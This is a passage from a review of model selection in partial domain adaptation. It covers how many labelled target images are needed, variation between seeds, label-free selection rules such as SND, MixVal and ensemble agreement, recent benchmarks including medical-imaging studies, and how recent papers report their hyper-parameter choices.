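| 100-RND on either dataset | 100 | 4.3 |

The figures for 1-SHOT are approximate, because it takes one image from each class instead of drawing at random from the whole collection.

A hundred images are enough to avoid selecting a very bad model. A model 25 points worse than its rival, like the one DEV selected for MPOT on VisDA, will almost never score higher. With six images, the same difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so the worse model could match or beat its rival by chance.

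Smaller differences are harder to detect. Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on 9% of target images, and B is right and A wrong on 5%, so A is four points more accurate. The standard error of the measured difference is about 3.7 points with 100 images and 7.4 with 25, so B will quite often score at least as well as A. With hundreds of candidates, the top scorer is likely to be a good model whose score was also raised by chance. A loss of about four points, as with MPOT on Office-Home, is therefore unsurprising. Where 100-RND lost only one point, many candidates may have been almost equally accurate, so choosing the wrong one reduced accuracy only slightly.

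Saito and colleagues also tested selection with a few target labels, in ordinary adaptation from real-world photographs to artistic images. They varied the number of labelled images from 1 to 20 per class and found that measured accuracy was unstable when there were few. They think developers who have a few labels should combine them with SND. SND's failure with MPOT suggests that these developers should at least reject SND's choice when it does poorly on the labelled images.

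### Variation between seeds

Even with all target labels, results could vary widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. The largest spread under ORACLE was 8.4 points, for PADA on the VisDA task from synthetic to real images. PADA's settings had been chosen with ORACLE on this same task, so the variation did not come from moving them to a new one.

For PADA on this task, a difference of a few points between two selection rules is weak evidence that one is better. Variation between runs is far too small to explain the 25- and 30-point drops for MPOT, but it could explain the 2.1-point selection gap for BA3US with ENT on VisDA if BA3US varies about as much as PADA. The same doubt applies to some of the original comparisons, because the published averages for AR and JUMBOT came from a single run per task.

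A poor selection rule can add variation. In ordinary adaptation on DomainNet, Saito and colleagues ran one adversarial method three times. The best model from each run averaged 65.6% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so training reliably produced a good candidate. The models that DEV selected from the same runs averaged 57.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

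## The authors' recommendations and later evidence, 2023 to 2026

Salvador and colleagues concluded that choosing a model without target labels remains unsolved in PDA. They suspected that the same holds for all domain adaptation, because researchers had first developed the label-free rules for the ordinary case, where both domains have the same classes. Most later studies have tested this wider suspicion rather than PDA itself.

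### Recommendations

Salvador and colleagues advise developers to test a model on labelled target images before using it. They found that model selection with 50 random labelled images gave lower accuracy than with 100, and they recommend at least 100.

They offer 100-RND, a rule for selecting a model, as the way to assess a model already chosen, which blurs the difference between choosing a model and checking it. If 240 candidates all had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, luck alone would raise the best score on 100 labelled images to about 87%. Real candidates share many of their errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's accuracy still requires a second set of labelled images.

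Mitliagkas and his co-authors recommend that researchers proposing new methods use at least three seeds, preferably 2020, 2021 and 2022, as in their study. Three runs will expose a very unstable method but give only a rough estimate of its average. JUMBOT with SND had a standard deviation of 4.2 points on VisDA, which with three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either side of the mean.

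They also ask anyone who introduces a new architecture to measure its effect separately, which is sensible given how much SAFN gained from its own bottleneck. Finally, they want each new method to come with a selection rule and a grid of hyper-parameter values. Saito and colleagues had already asked for more detail, including the number of held-back source images, the code for the search, and a plot of the rule's score against accuracy. They also urged researchers to consider tuning when designing a method, since many hyper-parameters are hard to tune without labels.

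### Objections to using target labels

Salvador and colleagues recommend collecting some target labels, although they concede that this breaks PDA's main assumption, that such labels are unavailable. They argue that nobody can deploy a PDA model with confidence otherwise, and that the uncertainty of choosing a model without labels justifies the cost of labelling. This is persuasive for most commercial uses, where 100 labels cost little compared with training hundreds of models, but less so where each label requires a specialist or the target data change so often that the labels soon go out of date.

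Salvador and colleagues argue that a developer who trained on 100 labelled target images would still need separate labelled images for model selection, even though training might be a better use of the 100. They add that the developer does not know the number of target classes, so 100 random images might include fewer than two per class, which is too few to divide between training and selection. They infer from the poor results of 1-SHOT that methods which train on target labels would need at least three images per class.

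The figure of fewer than two images per class comes from dividing 100 images among all 65 source classes of Office-Home. Only 25 of those classes are in the target domain, so the average is four, as the developer would discover while labelling. The developer could also use the labels to decide which source classes to drop. However, if the 25 target classes are equally common, there is about a one-in-three chance that the sample misses at least one of them. Salvador and colleagues acknowledge that labels can show which classes are absent, and they leave methods that use this information to future work. They did not compare the two uses of labels in an experiment, so they have shown that 100 labels are valuable for selection but not that selection is the best use for them.

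### Tests in ordinary domain adaptation

In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023), Ericsson, Li and Hospedales compared 15 label-free rules on six adaptation methods and 21 pairs of domains, including pairs from Office-Home and VisDA with their full sets of classes. They split the target images into three parts for training, calculating each rule's score and measuring final accuracy. For each method and pair of domains, they trained models with ten random hyper-parameter settings and saved 20 checkpoints of each, so each rule was used to choose among 200 checkpoints.

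Models selected with target labels averaged 69.87% accuracy. The best label-free rule, adjusted mutual information, reached 66.29%, 3.6 points lower. It measures how well clusters of target features match the classes that the model predicts. Selecting models by source accuracy gave 65.55%, by entropy 62.14%, and by SND 34.54%.

The gap of 3.6 points is much smaller than the 30 points that MPOT lost under SND, but it is large relative to the benefit of adaptation. With target labels for selection, the six methods averaged 4.3 points more than the source-only model. When source accuracy was used to select both the adapted and source-only models, the gain was 2.1 points, so selecting without target labels reduced the benefit by about half.

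Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) included data other than images in *SKADA-Bench*. The 2025 version covers 51 pairs of domains in images, text, tables and brain signals, and 20 methods that work on fixed features instead of training a deep network. The researchers chose hyper-parameters on one portion of the data and measured accuracy on another, repeating the split several times. Some methods lost up to 10 points of accuracy when hyper-parameters were chosen with the best label-free rule instead of with target labels.

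They also measured how closely each rule's score followed target accuracy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. SND, DEV and entropy scored 0.06 or less. Importance weighting, an older method related to DEV, scored 0.56, and circular validation scored 0.71. Circular validation adapts a model from source to target and uses it to label the target images. It then uses those labels to adapt back to the source domain and checks the result against the true source labels. A nearly perfect circular validation score could still accompany a target accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

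Circular validation would need changes before it could work for PDA. A perfect model would assign no target images to the extra source classes, so a second model trained on those assignments would have no examples of the extra classes and would mislabel every source image in them. A worse model that assigned some target images to the extra classes might score higher. Circular validation also requires training twice, so Lalou and colleagues left it out of their tests on deep networks.

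The accuracies in their main table are higher than a developer would get in practice. For each method, they report results with the label-free model-selection rule that gave the highest average target accuracy over the real datasets. Choosing that rule required target labels, which a developer would not have. Salvador and colleagues also relied on target labels when they singled out JUMBOT with SND.

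### Changing the class proportions

None of these tests removed classes from the target domain. The closest to PDA is *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), which varied how common each class was. Garg and colleagues started from 56 pairs of domains in 14 datasets and drew new target class proportions at random, at several levels of severity. They trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs. Some classes became rare, but the design did not require any to be absent, whereas PDA does.

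When the class proportions changed little, adaptation often improved on the source-only model. Under the most severe changes in the image datasets, every uncorrected method except Noisy Student did worse than that model. This negative transfer has much the same cause as in PDA, a mismatch between the class proportions of the two domains.

Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections. During training, they resampled the source images to balance the classes, and did the same with the target images according to the model's predicted labels. Afterwards, they adjusted the classifier's probabilities:

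f′ⱼ = p̂ⱼ fⱼ / Σₖ p̂ₖ fₖ

Here fⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and p̂ⱼ is the estimated share of that class in the target domain. The corrections often added 2 to 10 points when class proportions changed greatly, and they changed results by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. Ordinary methods with these corrections also beat methods that other researchers designed for changing proportions.

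The adjustment suits PDA because it removes any class with an estimated share of zero from the predictions. The resampling could do harm if the model wrongly labels a few target images as a source class that is absent from the target. Balancing the predicted classes would then repeat those images until they counted as much as a class that is present.

Garg and colleagues used accuracy on held-out source images to decide when to stop training. Using target accuracy instead changed results by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. These differences reflect only the choice of checkpoint. For settings specific to a method, the team followed the suggestions in its original paper, some of which may have come from tuning on target labels.

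### Medical images: ensembles and small labelling budgets

The largest recent test is by Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (August 2026). They adapted classifiers between hospitals, patient groups and types of scan, using brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. The test covered 11 adaptation tasks, 10 algorithms and 13 label-free rules. Its total of over 80,000 models consists of 50 checkpoints from each of roughly 1,600 training runs. Every task had two classes, such as pneumonia and no pneumonia, and both classes were present in both domains.

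Unlike Salvador and colleagues, they also tested how well each rule chose between algorithms, a choice that developers face if they have not settled on a method in advance. This proved much harder than choosing among one algorithm's checkpoints. On one brain-scan task, source error ranked the checkpoints of a single algorithm moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.57. When they pooled the ten highest-scoring checkpoints of every algorithm, the correlation was −0.04.

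They then tried two remedies. One was an ensemble that averaged the predictions of the checkpoints each of the 13 rules selected from every algorithm. The other was to label a few target images and keep the checkpoint that classified them best. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eleven tasks, with both classes counting equally.

| Selection | Target labels | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
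| Best single label-free rule for each task | none for choosing the model, all for identifying the rule | 78.2 |
| Ensemble | none | 78.0 |
| Small labelled set | 5 brain scans, or 1% of other images | 74.8 |
| Small labelled set | 15 brain scans, or 3% | 78.0 |
| Small labelled set | 25 brain scans, or 5% | 79.5 |
| ORACLE | all | 84.5 |

The ensemble's average is lower because of one chest X-ray task, where it reached only 55.1% and the best single rule reached 74.9%, apparently because the ensemble included too many poor checkpoints. Over the other ten tasks it averaged 80.3%, compared with 79.4% for the largest labelling budget, and on all five brain-scan tasks it beat selection with 25 labels. But a developer without labels would have no warning of this failure. An ensemble also requires training many algorithms and running many networks on each new image.

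The labelling results are less encouraging than those of Salvador and colleagues, who usually came within a point of ORACLE with 100 labels. With 25 labelled brain scans, the average gap was almost 8 points. Twenty-five images are too few to separate over a thousand candidates, because of the same sampling error that made 1-SHOT unreliable. For chest X-rays, even 1% can mean more than 260 images.

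Part of the gap may also be an artefact of how Xiong and colleagues measured it, and no selection rule could close that part. ORACLE chose the best checkpoint on the same target images that they used to report its accuracy, and for brain scans there were only about 100 of these images. In one of the brain scan datasets, each test set held about 17 patients with Alzheimer's disease, so a single patient changed the score by about 3 points. A checkpoint chosen from more than a thousand because it scored best on so few patients would probably do worse on new patients.

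These studies support the suspicion that model selection is a problem throughout domain adaptation, but they are only indirect evidence about PDA. Extra source classes give a model more ways to be confidently wrong, so selecting a model without target labels could well be harder in PDA. The size of the selection gap in medical tasks with two shared classes is weak evidence of its size with 40 extra classes.

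### Better label-free rules

Salvador and colleagues planned to look for model selection rules that perform as well as selection using target labels. Other researchers have since proposed several, which mostly test whether predictions are consistent with one another.

MixVal, which Dapeng Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023, labels target images with a model's own predictions and then mixes pairs of images, some from the same predicted class and some from different classes. A model scores well if its predictions for the mixtures agree with the labels derived from the original images. In the tests by Lalou and colleagues, MixVal scores had a correlation of 0.34 with target accuracy, higher than SND, DEV and entropy but well below circular validation.

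*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes EnsV as combining the predictions of all candidate models, treating the result as the correct answers, and estimating each candidate's accuracy against them. This works if the candidates' errors are varied enough to cancel out. If most candidates make the same mistake, EnsV counts that mistake as correct. This would happen, for example, if all the PDA models in a pool matched target bottles to source mugs.

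In July 2026, a month before their larger study, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues refined this idea in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*. Each of the 13 existing rules first picks a checkpoint from every algorithm. The researchers then average these checkpoints' predictions to get a reference label for each target image, and keep the checkpoint that agrees best with these labels. To measure agreement, they calculate the share of images with each reference label that the checkpoint assigns to the same class, then average these shares over the classes.

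On seven tasks, the models it selected averaged 84.5% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best existing rule. The gap to ORACLE fell from 9.3 points to 6.4. MixVal, one of the 13 rules, finished outside the top five, so its gap was at least 11 points. Building the reference from only the nominated checkpoints helped, since using all checkpoints gave 83.0%.

Both papers use the same five brain-scan tasks, so their results can be compared. The agreement rule, which uses no target labels, did better than selection with 25 labelled scans on four of the five. This is the strongest evidence so far that better label-free rules are worth pursuing, although it comes from the group that proposed the rule and, like the August results, was obtained without a separate test set.

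The rule's score gives every class equal weight, which would cause a problem in PDA that two-class tasks do not have. If the reference labels wrongly put two target images in a source class that the target domain lacks, those two would count as much as 200 images of a class it contains. If the labels put no images in that class, its share would be undefined (zero divided by zero). A PDA version of the rule would have to choose which classes to count, and would therefore need an estimate of which classes the target domain contains.

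Label-free rules can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* presents a method, CODA, that starts with a label-free estimate of each candidate's performance and then chooses which images to label. A developer would then avoid labelling images that do little to distinguish the leading candidates. Xiong and colleagues suggest in their August paper that this kind of selection might match their labelling results with fewer labels.

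### Practice in recent PDA papers

A few recent papers suggest that reporting has only partly changed. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2024), the group that developed AR, presented its successor, ARPM, in *Adversarial Reweighting with α-Power Maximization for Domain Adaptation*. They averaged results over three seeds, as Salvador and colleagues recommend, and released their code. They ran nearly all rival methods themselves on DomainNet but quoted rivals' scores from the original papers for the other four datasets. In their description of the experiments, they list the hyper-parameter values for each dataset but give no rule for selecting them. They explain that they set a lower learning rate on VisDA and Office-31 because training converges faster there, but that does not explain how they chose the specific values.

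In *GCA*, presented at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, Chen and Ren (2026) introduced a PDA method that aligns images of the same class across domains and pushes the features of different classes towards right angles. In the main text, they state no selection rule and leave implementation details to an appendix, but they report testing 25 combinations of two hyper-parameters on one Office-31 task. Accuracy ranged from 95.8% to 96.4%, and the main results also list 96.4%. That match would be expected if they had tuned on target labels, but it does not prove that they did, and an average setting would have scored only 0.3 points lower.

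The Office-Home comparison is harder to interpret. GCA averages 77.6%, the highest figure in its table, while Salvador and colleagues obtained 77.3% from the 2021 method MPOT under ORACLE. The table omits ARPM, with 81.8%, and AR, which has a published Office-Home average of 78.29% and appears in the paper's Office-31 and VisDA results. Several baseline scores match much older publications. The source-only row matches Liang and colleagues' 2020 figure, and the PADA row matches Cao and colleagues' 2018 figure. This is the same mismatched pair that makes PADA's gain look like less than one point instead of more than eight.

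Two PDA papers from 2025 also test sensitivity to hyper-parameters. *Soft-Masked Semi-Dual Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* studies the weights of two loss terms on one ImageCLEF task and one Office-31 task. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* reports that its method performs best on an Office-Home task at a learning rate of 0.001, and well at other values. Such tests are useful because a method that works over a wide range of settings needs less careful hyper-parameter selection. But they rely on target labels, usually cover only one or two tasks, and do not show how to find a good setting on new data.

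*Decision Boundary Optimization-Informed Domain Adaptation* (2025), a paper on ordinary domain adaptation, is unusual in stating openly that hyper-parameters cannot be tuned without target labels. It then searches for the "optimal" settings empirically, as earlier research did, and lists different values for different datasets.

These papers are too few to establish how common each practice is, but they show that a PDA method could still appear at a major conference in 2026 without a selection rule in its main text, more than three years after Salvador and colleagues asked for one.
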